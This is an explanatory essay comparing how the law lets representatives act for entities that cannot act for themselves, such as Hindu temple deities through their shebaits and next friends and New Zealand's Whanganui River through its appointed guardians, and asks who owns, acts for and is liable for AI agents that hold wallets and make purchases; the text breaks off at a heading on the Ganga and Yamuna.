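# Who speaks for an entity that cannot represent itself, and what that means for AI agents holding assets

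## Legal persons, representatives and AI agents that hold assets

Legal representation is the body of rules under which one person acts for an entity that cannot act for itself. A newborn can inherit a fortune and a company can own a factory, but neither can exercise its rights unaided, so the law provides for a human being to act for it. India has extended similar treatment to temples and their deities, and New Zealand to a river.

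AI agents present the reverse combination. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own over many steps, such as paying, trading or agreeing to terms. The name comes from computer science and does not imply that the system is an agent in law. An AI agent can find a hotel room, negotiate the price and send the money, but English and American law do not treat it as able to own the money or owe the price. When the payment goes wrong, somebody else has to be responsible. The older arrangements for deities, children and companies are an obvious place to look for ways to decide who.

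### The basic vocabulary

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to own property, owe debts, sue and be sued, whether or not it is human. The Law Commission (2025), which reviews the law of England and Wales, notes in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* that theorists often describe legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations. The bundle can differ between kinds of legal person, and a company's is different from a human being's. Saylor Academy's *Relationships between Principal and Agent* gives the example of General Motors, which builds cars but exists and works only through people.

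Capacity is the legal ability to perform binding acts oneself. A seven-year-old who inherits a painting owns it, but she cannot reliably bind herself to a contract to sell it. She is a legal person with limited capacity. Whoever acts for such an entity is its representative, a term that covers guardians, trustees, temple managers and company directors. If the girl's uncle is her guardian and decides whether to auction the painting, he is her representative.

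A principal is the person or firm that an agent acts for and that the agent's authorised acts bind. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an assistant at three in the afternoon that a document must reach an address 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The manager is the principal, and she probably has to pay the $150. She never mentioned a courier, but the assistant's authority depends on what a reasonable person in the assistant's position would have understood her to want, and the job was urgent.

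Fiduciary duty is the duty to act loyally for another's benefit, without undisclosed conflicts or unauthorised profit. An estate agent breaches it if he quietly sells a client's house to his own brother-in-law at a low price, even if the client never forbade such a sale. Nobody can list every wish in advance, and the duty exists largely to cover what the instructions leave out.

Standing is the right to bring a particular complaint before a court. If a builder ruins a kitchen, the householder who hired him can sue, but a neighbour who saw it happen cannot. This rule creates a problem when the victim is an entity that cannot speak, because the party with the right to sue cannot do so itself. One remedy is a next friend, a person who brings a lawsuit for someone who cannot sue alone.

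### Owning, acting for, and contracting for

A single sale can involve three relations that are easy to confuse. Suppose the uncle hires an auctioneer, who sells the girl's painting to a collector. The girl owns the painting until the sale, and the uncle acts for her. The auctioneer is an agent in the contractual sense, with the power to commit the seller to a contract with a stranger.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that issues statements on how English private law applies to new technology, explains in its *Legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* (2019) that an owner is broadly entitled to control and enjoy a thing to the exclusion of anyone else. The law recognises that entitlement against everyone, whereas a personal right holds only against someone who has taken on a duty. The difference matters most when someone cannot pay their debts. If the uncle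 goes bankrupt, his creditors have no claim on the painting, because it was never his.

The law or a court, not the girl, gives the uncle his power to act for her. She can neither instruct nor dismiss him, so any check on what he does has to come from somebody else.

Agency, by contrast, rests on agreement. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under her control. The principal can issue new instructions or end the arrangement. The law also protects third parties who deal with the agent. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* include the rule of apparent authority, under which an act the principal never approved can still bind her if something she said or did led the third party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. And an agent who hides that he has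 a principal becomes a party to the contract himself, as Desai and Riedl explain, because the third party could judge only the agent's ability to perform.

An AI agent fits none of the three relations. It cannot own, nobody has appointed it a guardian, and agency law excludes it. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on the subject that people and organisations can be agents but a machine or computer program cannot, even when it serves as an intermediary. Desai and Riedl argue that software cannot be an agent because it cannot consent to a relationship and because the threat of having to pay damages does not discipline it as it does a person. A program has no pay to lose, whereas a human agent who exceeds his authority may lose his pay or become liable for the deal.

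Desai and Riedl still use agency law as a specification of harms to avoid, and then ask which of those harms engineering can prevent. A seller's software interface, for instance, can refuse an order outside set limits, which is a firmer restraint than a human agent's fear of a lawsuit. They also find that current computer science has no worked-out counterpart to the duty of loyalty or the rules on conflicts of interest. An AI shopping agent does much of what the auctioneer does, but its legal status is roughly that of a tool, like the auctioneer's telephone. The law on contracts made by software governs how courts bind the user to its bargains.

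### Why controlling a wallet is not owning the money

A wallet is software that holds the secret key controlling a cryptocurrency balance. In Bitcoin, the key is a random 256-bit number mathematically linked to a public address. To make a payment, the wallet creates a record of the transfer and signs it with the key. The computers that maintain the shared ledger check the signature and, if it is valid, treat the balance as linked to the recipient's key. They do not check who produced the signature, so a thief or a program with the key can transfer the balance just as the owner can.

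The UKJT's starting point in 2019 was that a person who lawfully acquires knowledge and control of a key generally owns the asset, much as the law presumes that a person in lawful possession of an umbrella owns it. But an employee or custodian may hold the key for someone else, in which case the rules of agency or trust determine who owns the asset. A hacker who steals the key does not become the lawful owner.

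Control, then, is evidence of ownership. To help identify the owner of a digital asset, the UKJT's *Report on Control of Digital Assets* surveys the ways people control such assets. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), these include holding the key directly, requiring several keyholders to approve a transaction, leaving the decision to an automated protocol, and having a custodian keep the key for the person entitled to the benefit. An AI agent's wallet could follow any of these patterns, so an agent that "has a wallet" may be able to move the money alone, or may only be able to ask someone else to move it.

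The English High Court case *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor* (2026) illustrates how someone can control an asset without owning it. Mr Yuen was the lawful owner of about 2,323 Bitcoin, which the law firm Reed Smith reports were worth between £160 million and £180 million. He kept the key on a PIN-protected device with no internet connection, but anyone who had the "seed phrase", a list of 24 random words, could recreate the wallet on another device. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Crypto and conversion*, he alleges that his estranged wife and her sister obtained those words through secret recordings. If this unproved allegation is true, the two women gained complete control of the coins without any right to them.

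The 2019 statement does not discuss AI agents as keyholders, but its presumption is about a person with lawful control of the key, and an AI agent is not a person in law. On that reasoning, the agent cannot be the owner or a custodian for somebody else. Title has to rest with someone behind the agent, in the simple case the user who put the money in. New York's commercial code also refers to a person. The New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* sets out a test under which control is a power that the record or its system gives to "the person". On that wording, a program with the only copy of a key would have technical control but not control under the statute.

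Legal title to the coins matters for inheritance, for bankruptcy and for deciding who may demand the key from a person who has it. But a court enforces title by giving orders to people, so if no person can produce the key, the owner has a good claim but cannot recover the coins. One can therefore object, with some force, that title is a fiction when only the program can move the coins, because the program then owns them in every way that counts. The UKJT rejected the broader view that cryptoassets lie outside the law, but it conceded that their design may put practical obstacles in a court's way. An AI agent with no identifiable owner is a harder case than one with a careless owner, because a court may have nobody to order to produce the key.

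The same statement gives an example that is relevant to mistakes as well as thefts. If Chuck steals Alice's painting and sells it to Bob, Alice can demand it back from Bob, even if he is innocent. The UKJT thought she could not do this with a cryptoasset, because the transfer creates a new asset, which Bob owns, and leaves Alice's old one spent. Her complaint would then be about Chuck's misconduct. If an AI agent, rather than Chuck, had spent Alice's coins with Bob against her instructions, she would have just as much reason to complain, but she could not sue the agent and would need to find a person or firm responsible for it.

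### What AI agents can do with money in late 2026

By late 2026 consumers could have AI agents buy things for them, and every such purchase is also a contract. On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which works with payment cards and is not a cryptocurrency wallet. It replaces the card details with a token and lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, make purchases for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user still reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan, though the goal is to give agents more control eventually. In July the payments company MoonPay had introduced PayBox, which a user can fund from a bank account or with cryptocurrency. The user's Claude or ChatGPT agent can then spend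 the money on plain-English instructions at any merchant equipped to deal with agents (Fortune, 2026). In June Fortune (2026) had reported on Mastercard's plans for agents that procure services for businesses, such as one authorised by a coffee shop to buy web services and advertising for a launch. OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy their own extra computing within limits set by the user, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), and firms are experimenting with systems that pay invoices, rebalance portfolios and execute trades. Steele notes that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms.

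### Five questions to ask of any representative

The arrangements for deities, rivers, children, trusts and AI agents differ a good deal in form. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who appoints the representative, and who can remove them? Shareholders can vote out a director. A child cannot sack her guardian, so that power has to lie elsewhere. A user can normally switch off a shopping agent, provided that it runs on a service which the user or the supplier controls.
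2. What may the representative do? Some can sell everything and others need permission for each large transaction. For an AI agent, the record of what the user has authorised, including limits and conditions, is its mandate.
3. Whose interest counts? A guardian must put the child first. With an AI agent the user, the company that built it and the merchant it buys from may all want different things.
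4. Who may complain to a court? A strict duty is worth little if nobody has standing to enforce it.
5. Who pays when something goes wrong, and out of what assets?

The last question is especially hard for AI agents because they fall outside vicarious liability, the doctrine that often makes an employer pay for harm an employee does at work. In a statement on AI harms, published in final form in July 2026, the UKJT concluded that one can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and that an AI tool is not a legal person, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* calls agency and vicarious liability a dead end for truly autonomous systems, and favours compulsory insurance or a pooled compensation fund. The UKJT was more optimistic. Its central conclusion, according to Freshfields, is that English law can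 generally deal with harms from AI without a wholly new regime, by allocating responsibility among people and firms.

These views differ less than they seem to, because a user or developer who cannot be liable for the AI agent's wrong can still be liable for their own, such as careless design or supervision. Liability is doubtful when everyone took reasonable care. The Law Commission sees a possible "liability gap" in these cases, with nobody liable, though it adds that the law already leaves some harms uncompensated and that a gap is not always a defect. Baker McKenzie (2026) finds that in the United States, the humans and entities behind the agent are generally accountable. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), reporting an analysis by the firm Gamma Law, lists users, developers and platform operators as those who might be held accountable.

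In June 2026 it was still unresolved who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. ChatGPT Wallet, which followed in November, preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes and requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). A user who approved the basket with a fingerprint will find it hard to argue that the agent acted without authority, but a user who delegated the whole errand will have a better argument, and it is less clear who should then bear the loss.

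## Hindu deities and the managers of their property

Under Indian law, a Hindu temple deity can own land, sue a trespasser and owe income tax. Because it cannot sign a lease or brief a lawyer, a human manager called a shebait does so for it. Many shebaits inherit the position. Judges have been deciding disputes over such property since at least the 1860s, and have answered the five questions about appointment, powers, loyalty, standing and payment in unusual detail.

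### What the law counts as the person

Pilgrims to the temple at Dakor, in western India, laid money and valuables before the deity Shri Ranchhod Raiji. Hereditary attendants, the shevaks, collected these offerings, paid for the daily worship and divided the surplus among themselves. *Understanding The Misunderstood* (Shrivastava and Tiwari, 2021) recounts that in 1861 they asked the government to waive income tax on the offerings because these belonged to the idol. Later the shevaks claimed the same offerings as their absolute property. The temple's hereditary manager and some of its priests sued them. In 1887 the Bombay High Court held that Hindu law recognises artificial legal persons and that the shevaks were the deity's servants. It ordered the recovery of whatever they had misappropriated.

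The offerings already had an owner, so the shevaks who collected them could not simply keep them. Donors who testified had not tracked what became of their gifts, but they wanted the worship to continue. In a lean year, it might fail if the shevaks had squandered earlier offerings.

The sense in which a deity owns property is less clear. According to Davis, a historian of South Asian religion, temple inscriptions in medieval southern India treated the image as a living god who owned the temple and its lands, with human administrators as the god's agents. Some Brahmin legal scholars disagreed. Medhatithi, a ninth-century commentator, argued that gods cannot own property because they can neither use wealth as they please nor protect it. Judges in the late nineteenth century compromised by adopting the Roman idea of the juristic person. Under this approach, the deity owned property, but only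 in an "ideal sense", as the embodiment of the donor's religious purpose. The jurist Bijan Kumar Mukherjea gave a practical reason for not treating God as the legal owner. If the Supreme Being owned the property, the Supreme Being of one temple might have a claim against the Supreme Being of another.

The Supreme Court of India took a similar view in *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs v. Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019), its judgment on the disputed site at Ayodhya. The judges held that the idol is merely the form and that the deity's legal personality does not depend on the idol's continued existence. They explained that courts had devised this personality to give legal effect to gifts for a pious purpose. Supreme Court Observer's *Judgment Summary* lists two aims behind it: to guard endowed property against mismanagement and to protect the interests of devotees.

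On this reasoning, a deity can outlast its temple. In 1976 a labourer in the southern village of Pathur dug up a medieval bronze of the god Shiva and sold it for about 200 rupees. A Canadian collector eventually bought it in London for around £250,000. Although the temple was in ruins, an English judge accepted Shiva as a plaintiff who embodied the intention of the temple's unknown twelfth-century founder. The judge ruled that the god had a better claim than the collector. Davis adds that many Hindus in southern India instead believed the god himself had won the case.

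A purpose is not always enough to create a legal person. In a dispute from Mirzapur, the Allahabad High Court (2026) heard an appeal by worshippers who called themselves the next friend of an idol of Lord Rama. Agrawal (2026) reports in *Where Idol Was Never Installed, No Juristic Person Came Into Existence* that a landholder gave away several plots in 1949 on condition that the recipient install such an idol there, manage the property and take none of the income for himself. Nobody installed one, and the recipient's heirs divided the land and sold parts of it. The worshippers lost because, without an idol, there had never been a legal person to own the land.

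The Ayodhya and Mirzapur rulings are compatible because centuries-old worship can survive the loss of an idol, while a donor's hope of future worship does not create a deity. Together, though, they have the awkward result that a manager who never installs the idol may be safer than one who installs it and then steals from it, since if the idol is never installed there is no owner to complain. The Allahabad court softened this result by finding that the donor had never intended a complete endowment. He had made no provision for worship, and the deed was in substance a private gift.

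### The shebait's powers and private interests

Shaw (1925) gave the standard description of the shebait's position in *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*, comparing it to that of the manager of an infant heir's estate. The comparison explains why the shebait has wide powers over property that belongs to the deity. It fails in one respect, because an infant heir grows up and can then call the manager to account, while a deity is "a minor in perpetuity", a Rajasthan High Court phrase cited in Casemine's *The Doctrine of "Next Friend" in Indian Jurisprudence*.

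The deity holds title to the property, whereas an English trustee holds the legal title himself. The shebait, the deity's manager, possesses and manages the property, and ordinarily only the shebait can sue to protect it. In 1869 the Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from British India, held that a shebait could not sell the deity's land outright but could grant customary leases and similar lesser interests. Even fixing the rent for a long period was a breach of duty, presumably because later managers could not raise it as prices rose.

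In 1875 the same court did allow the shebait to borrow for worship, for the upkeep of the temple and for defending the deity against hostile lawsuits, as long as the debt was in proportion to an existing need. Judgments on such debts bound later shebaits as representatives of the deity's estate, so a lender could seek repayment from the deity's property even after the shebait who had borrowed the money died. The deity's estate therefore bears the costs that its manager properly incurs.

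The office of shebait creates a conflict of interest. The shebait may have a personal interest in the income from the property, and managers who keep the surplus, as the Dakor shevaks did, gain by spending less on worship. If the founder does not name a shebait, the office normally passes to his heirs, who are not chosen for honesty or competence.

The law tolerates this personal interest up to a point. Courts will even recognise a de facto shebait, someone who manages the property without legal title to the office, because the property needs a protector. But according to the Supreme Court of India, if he claims the property as his own, he becomes a trespasser and can no longer rely on his position to sue. That rule deals with open theft but is less useful against a shebait who sells too cheaply or sincerely confuses the deity's interest with his own.

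### A family idol in Calcutta

The 1925 case involved this kind of confusion. Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy Calcutta resident, had consecrated an idol in his house before he died in 1846 and left 600 rupees a month for its worship. By 1917 three of his descendants were taking turns as shebait, each for a year. When Pramatha Nath Mullick's turn came that April, he wanted to move the idol to his own house for the year, as he had in 1911 and 1914.

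Pradyumna Kumar Mullick, who had since come of age, objected. He relied on a deed of 1888 in which Mutty Lal's adopted son had dedicated a building to the idol. Under the deed, nobody could remove the idol unless the family first provided another building of equal or greater value. An appeal court in Calcutta felt bound by the deed and decided against Pramatha.

Pradyumna's side argued that the founder had left the idols to his son as personal property. When judges pressed the point, counsel conceded that on this view the son could have thrown them into the river. The Privy Council rejected the argument. Shaw held that the deed gave the idol a building but did not dispose of the idol itself. "The will of the idol" had to decide where it was located, and the shebait, its guardian, expressed that will. The shebait had to act consistently with reverent worship and with the family members' right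 to take part in it.

Pramatha was the shebait for that year, but he did not win outright. The judges noticed that nobody in the case had spoken for the idol alone. The shebaits had argued about their own rights, although the outcome might vitally affect the idol. The women of the family also had a stake, because they were entitled to worship but could not become managers. The Privy Council set aside both lower courts' decisions and sent the case back to the Calcutta court, which was to appoint a disinterested next friend for the idol, bring the women into the case and draw up a scheme for the worship.

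The phrase "the will of the idol" is troublesome because the only evidence of that will was the guardian's account of it. Taken alone, the phrase would let a shebait present his own preference as the deity's. The remedy is more useful, because a conflict between the managers' interests and the idol's was enough to justify a separate representative for the idol, without proof that anyone had stolen or lied.

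### A house sold in Kanpur

In *Pramatha Nath Mullick* the parties were already in court, and the judges could arrange for someone to represent the idol. The situation is harder when the only person entitled to sue is the one who caused the loss.

In January 1942 the manager of a temple in Kanpur sold a house belonging to the deity Shri Thakur Radhaballabhji for 10,000 rupees. He did not try to get it back. Four years later Yasodanandan, a worshipper who had been helping him run the temple, sued as the deity's next friend. The buyer replied that the house was dilapidated, that rebuilding it would have been expensive and unprofitable, and that a prudent manager would have sold it. He also argued that only the shebait could represent the deity. The trial court and the High Court both found that the price was inadequate and that the sale had not benefited the deity.

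In *Bishwanath And Anr vs Shri Thakur Radhaballabhji & Ors* (Subba Rao, 1967), the Supreme Court held that when the shebait leaves the deity "in the lurch", a worshipper has an "ad hoc power of representation" and can sue to protect the deity's interest. The Chief Justice reasoned that if only the shebait could sue, the courts would in effect be approving his breach of duty, because a manager who has made an improper sale will seldom admit it and sue to reverse it. If worshippers first had to replace him, the process would be long and complicated, and the deity might suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The court rejected two earlier rulings, from Patna and Orissa, that had required this.

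The power arises because the shebait has failed, and it extends only to protecting the deity's interest, so a worshipper who recovers a house does not become its manager. Yasodanandan was also a strong candidate for the role, since he knew the temple's affairs.

The court ordered the buyer to give up the house and pay 1,400 rupees for past profits, but only if the deity's side returned his 10,000 rupees within two months. The judgment doesn't mention any order for the manager, who had made the sale, to supply that money. If he had already spent the proceeds, somebody else would have had to find 10,000 rupees to recover the deity's house. A next friend could challenge the sale on the deity's behalf, but that didn't fully settle who would pay to reverse it.

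### Ayodhya and the rival representatives

The same device later determined who could speak for a deity in a bitterly contested case over about 1,500 square yards of land at Ayodhya, India. Many Hindus believe that Lord Ram was born there, and a mosque, the Babri Masjid, had stood on the site for centuries. Hindu activists placed idols inside the mosque in December 1949, and a crowd destroyed it in December 1992.

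In 1989, Deoki Nandan Agrawal, a retired judge of the Allahabad High Court, filed a suit as next friend of Ram Lalla, the god in infant form. The plaintiffs were the deity, the birthplace and Agrawal. But the Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu religious order, had claimed since 1959 to be the deity's shebait, or manager. International Business Times explains that if this claim was correct, only the Akhara could sue for the deity, unless it had acted against the deity's interests.

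The Supreme Court held that the Akhara was not the shebait. It had no deed of appointment, so it had to prove exclusive and uninterrupted management over a sufficient period. The evidence showed that its members had been present at the site, had helped pilgrims and had at times performed some of a manager's tasks, but other people had constantly contested their role. The Akhara had also sued too late, more than nine years after a court-appointed receiver took charge in January 1950, when the law allowed six. Because there was no lawful shebait, a worshipper could sue for the deity.

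The judges also accepted Agrawal's explanation for suing so long after everyone else. Nobody had made the deity a party to the earlier suits, and he feared that the leading parties were pursuing their own interests. According to the Supreme Court Observer, the court found instances in the Akhara's 1989 written statement where the Akhara had acted against the deity's interest.

In 2010 the Allahabad High Court divided the site equally among the deity, the Akhara and the Sunni Central Waqf Board, which represented the Muslim claim. Nobody had asked for a division, and the Supreme Court overturned it in 2019. The court awarded the whole site to the deity because, on the balance of probabilities, the Hindu side had better evidence of possession. It also found that Muslims had been wrongly deprived of their mosque, and ordered the authorities to give the Waqf Board five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya.

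The court told the central government to set up a trust or similar body to receive the site and build a temple, and to give the Akhara an appropriate role in its management. The next friend had represented the deity in court, but he did not take charge of the land he had helped to win. Separating the two roles gives some protection against people who volunteer as next friend to gain control of the property.

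The Supreme Court declined to recognise the birthplace, Agrawal's other plaintiff, as a legal person. His side's counsel had argued that the land was one, and that the rival claims had to fail because nobody can own or divide a person. The Court reasoned that if a religious group's belief could turn land into a person, that belief alone would extinguish everyone else's title. Prakash quotes the judges' refusal to reduce title to a question of "which community's faith is stronger". They also thought that making the land a person would serve no purpose that the deity's legal personhood did not already serve. The deity needs to be a person so that it can hold property, but the land is the property, and making it a person would only put it beyond the reach of the law.

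### Power over property, and the courts' safeguards

Even with the land excluded, whoever is accepted as speaking for the deity may gain influence over very valuable property. The Caravan's *False Idols* (2018), published before the final Ayodhya judgment, argues that the next-friend rule let political organisations into the dispute. It says that all of Ram Lalla's next friends after Agrawal had ties to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh or the Vishwa Hindu Parishad, two Hindu nationalist organisations. The article also contrasts idols with companies, whose directors ultimately answer to shareholders who can say what they want, whereas nobody can check with a deity whether its representative has described its wishes correctly.

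Political ties do not prove that a next friend is disloyal, since a member of a Hindu nationalist organisation may sincerely want what other worshippers want. The more serious worry is that worshippers disagree, and the first to file suit may speak for all of them. Treating the deity as a purpose helps, because a judge can ask whether a proposed use of the property supports worship without guessing what a god prefers. But it does not settle which worshippers, or what kind of worship, should count.

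If someone contests the next friend's good faith, the Supreme Court of India requires the judge to examine both the next friend's intentions and their ability to represent the deity. The judge may also do this when no one has raised a challenge. A court can remove an unsuitable next friend and appoint another. The suit must be in the deity's name, so that any recovery goes to the deity.

Some older decisions required or preferred a court appointment before anyone other than the shebait could sue. According to Casemine, courts have not treated prior appointment as essential since the Kanpur case, and the Allahabad High Court has held that letting a suit proceed without objection amounts to accepting the next friend. This helps a worshipper who has to act quickly against a dishonest manager, but it also makes the start of the case the weak point, because a self-appointed representative may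 face no real examination unless an opponent asks for one.

The Mirzapur ruling also limits who may sue. The plaintiffs relied only on their devotion to Lord Rama and claimed no right of worship at the site. Agrawal reports that the judge called them complete strangers to the property and held that devotion alone gave them no standing to challenge its private owners. Such rules keep out busybodies, but if courts apply them too strictly, they will also keep out the only people who care enough to sue.

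### Constitutional rights at Sabarimala

All the rights in these cases concern property. In July 2018 the lawyer J. Sai Deepak argued before the Supreme Court that the deity Ayyappan, as a legal person, also had constitutional rights, including freedom of religion and a right to privacy that protected his celibacy. Ayyappan's temple at Sabarimala, in Kerala, excluded women between the ages of ten and fifty, and its defenders explained the rule by his vow of celibacy.

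The court ruled against the exclusion that September. Only one judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, addressed this argument in writing, and he rejected it. He reasoned that a deity may be a legal person for limited purposes without having constitutional rights. Shrivastava and Tiwari disagree. They point out that the Constitution gives several rights to any "person" without defining the word, and that the statute governing the Constitution's interpretation defines "person" to include companies and associations. They read the word as broad enough to include a deity.

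The text leaves room for their view, but Chandrachud's answer fits the property cases better. Courts made deities legal persons to protect gifts and worship. When a next friend recovers a house for a deity, the person who loses it had no right to it. But a constitutional right would let whoever speaks for the deity oppose the claims of living worshippers, and at Sabarimala the worshippers disagreed about what the god wanted. Trupti Desai, a devout campaigner for women's entry to temples, refused to believe that a god would want women kept out.

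### From deities to AI

*Recognising generative and autonomous AI as a 'juridical person'* (Ganguli, 2024) proposes extending the reasoning about deities to software. It starts with DABUS, an AI system that its builder, Stephen Thaler, named as the inventor in patent applications around the world. Most patent offices and courts refused the applications because their laws require a human inventor. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that DABUS was not a person and could not be an inventor, and that owning DABUS did not by itself give Thaler a right to the patents.

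Ganguli thinks Indian law could reach a different result. The Patents Act lets a "person" who claims to be the true and first inventor apply for a patent. The Act includes the government in that term and does not limit it to human beings. He argues that the Supreme Court recognised a deity as a person in the Ayodhya case although it had no deed of dedication, no shebait and no temple building. He thinks courts could take the same creative step for autonomous AI, allowing it to be both inventor and applicant, alone or jointly with someone else. If courts will not do so, he proposes that legislators create a special regime.

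The Ayodhya judgment also contains the best argument against Ganguli. In passages he quotes, the judges explained that legal personality does not bring a full set of rights. Its limits depend on the reasons for granting it, and the rights of artificial persons ultimately serve human interests. A deity's personality protects gifts that people have already made and worship that they want to continue. The judges denied personality to the birthplace, which shows that long-standing devotion to a thing is not enough if making it a person would serve no proper legal purpose. Ganguli would have to identify the people who need an AI system to hold a patent and explain why a patent in a human's name would not serve them as well. The UK judges remarked that Thaler's case might have gone differently if he had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a tool, so a human may be able to patent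 at least some of these inventions.

Ganguli also does not say who would be the shebait. Somebody would have to sign the AI system's application, license the patent and collect the royalties, and the obvious candidate is the firm that built or runs the system. He acknowledges that it is still unclear how to divide liability between the system, its creators and its operators. Until that is settled, the firm could collect income in the name of an owner that never objects, much as the Dakor shevaks did, while arguing that the system should be liable for any harm. At Dakor the manager and priests took the shevaks to court, and in Kanpur a worshipper sued, but an AI system has no worshippers with a reason to do the same.

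## Rivers with appointed guardians

In 1972, an American law professor suggested appointing guardians for rivers, and decades later legislators in New Zealand and Spain and two judges in northern India put versions of the idea into law. The rules on who could speak for a deity had instead developed case by case in Indian courts, because people kept giving property to temples.

### Stone's proposal

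In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), Christopher Stone of the University of Southern California argued that somebody should be able to sue on a stream's behalf. At the time, a polluted stream mattered in court mainly because of the people who owned land beside it. If a mill fouled the water, a farmer downstream could sue, but he could also decide that a lawsuit cost too much, accept a payment to keep quiet, or pollute the stream himself. If he won, the court measured his losses, and he could spend the money as he liked. Under Stone's proposal, the court would count the damage to the stream, and the remedy would go towards repairing it.

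Under Stone's scheme, anyone who believed that a natural object was in danger could ask a court to appoint a guardian for it, much as courts do for adults who can no longer manage their own affairs. He thought established conservation groups, such as the Sierra Club in the United States, would be suitable. A river's guardian could inspect the river, sue polluters and hold any damages in a trust fund. Stone pointed out that the law had once treated children as less than persons and had since given rights even to trusts and companies, and that such changes had seemed unthinkable beforehand.

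Lawyers routinely speak for abstractions such as states and companies, and a river at least shows physical signs of harm, which helps answer the objection that nobody can know what it wants. Stone wrote that he could tell his lawn needed water from its yellowing patches and dry soil. He thought he was surer of that than a government lawyer could be that "the United States" wanted to appeal against a judgment. He argued that the guardian of a stand of pines choking in smog could likewise be more confident that the trees wanted the smog stopped than a company's directors could be that the company wanted to pay a dividend.

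This answer works well for a river full of sewage, but less well when the choice is between two tolerable conditions. A guardian asked whether to remove an old dam may find that removal would help migrating fish but destroy a wetland that has formed behind it. The river's physical state does not determine which matters more, so the choice will partly reflect what people value about the river.

Stone also saw that a legal person could owe money. Rivers drown people and ruin crops, and he suggested that the trust fund might compensate the victims. But he was unsure how to assign blame, and asked whether the river, the mountains or the snow is responsible when the Nile floods.

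In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that the Sierra Club had no standing to challenge a Walt Disney development in California. Justice William O. Douglas cited Stone's article in his dissent, according to USC Gould School of Law.

### The Whanganui River

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which became law on 20 March 2017, settled long-standing claims against the Crown (the New Zealand state) by Whanganui Iwi, the Māori people of the river. The Act recognises the river from the mountains to the sea, including its physical and metaphysical elements, as a single living whole called Te Awa Tupua. It gives Te Awa Tupua all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person.

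The new legal person, Te Awa Tupua, also received the Crown's parts of the riverbed. Nobody may sell or mortgage that land while it remains riverbed, but it can be leased for less than 35 years. The Act did not create ownership of the water, and it preserved existing permits. A company that wants to dam or divert the river does not need the guardians' consent. The guardians may have a say over a new structure on the riverbed, but they can usually only take part in someone else's decision about the water.

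The river acts through an office called Te Pou Tupua, which two people hold together. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other after consulting colleagues. Since the first appointment, that minister has been the Minister for the Environment. Each side must invite the other's comments on its candidate, and they then appoint the pair jointly for three years. Both nominators must agree to remove either person during the term, so a minister who dislikes the guardians' position on a hydroelectric scheme cannot dismiss even the Crown's own nominee, but can decline to nominate that person again.

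Finlayson and Albert (2017) announced the first holders of the office, Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira, in *First Te Pou Tupua appointed*. The Whanganui Chronicle described the office as a single role representing neither the Crown nor iwi. That fits the statutory duty to act in the interests of Te Awa Tupua and consistently with four values. One is that the river sustains the life and natural resources within it and the well-being of its communities. Another is that the iwi and hapū have an inalienable connection with the river and a responsibility for its health. Parliament partly answered the question of what the river's interests are by writing these values into the statute. The guardians still have to interpret the values, but critics can check their decisions against the text.

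People with competing uses for the river are represented in a separate strategy group of up to 17 members, including representatives of iwi, local councils, tourism, farming and Genesis Energy, a power company. The group writes a plan for the whole river, which officials must take into account. This keeps bargaining between users apart from the job of speaking for the river, a separation the shebaits of the Calcutta idol never had.

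The guardians must publish an annual report with audited accounts, which a minister presents to Parliament, and must find ways of reporting to the iwi and hapū. But the provisions on Te Pou Tupua do not let an ordinary resident sue in the river's name if the guardians do nothing.

### The river's fund and its debts

Te Awa Tupua has a fund, Te Korotete, to support its health and well-being. The Crown paid in NZ$30 million under the settlement, and anyone else may contribute. The guardians administer the fund and must seek advice from a small advisory group, but they make the final decision. They must distribute the Crown's capital through a competitive grants process. The income from that capital, and any money from other sources, can also cover the costs of their own work.

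The two people who hold the office of Te Pou Tupua are not personally liable for what they do in good faith within their functions. The office itself is responsible for the river's liabilities, with exceptions. Te Awa Tupua does not have to clean up contamination that occurred while the Crown held the land, or answer for structures and authorised activities that predate the transfer. The Crown keeps whatever liabilities it already had for these. Te Awa Tupua is also not liable for public access to the river or for navigation, but the list of liabilities the Crown keeps does not mention these. A canoeist hurt on the river might therefore find that neither Te Awa Tupua nor the Crown is responsible as landowner.

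A debt connected with the transferred riverbed may also be more than the office can pay. In that case the guardians must notify the ministers of finance and land information and the trustees of Ngā Tāngata Tiaki o Whanganui, the trust that acts for Whanganui Iwi. All of them must consider proposals for meeting the debt. The ministers and trustees may agree to help, but the Act does not oblige them to. The fund is also an uncertain source of compensation, because the Crown's capital is earmarked for grants. Although Parliament protected the guardians from financial ruin, a person with a large claim against the river has no guarantee of payment.

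### The Ganga and the Yamuna

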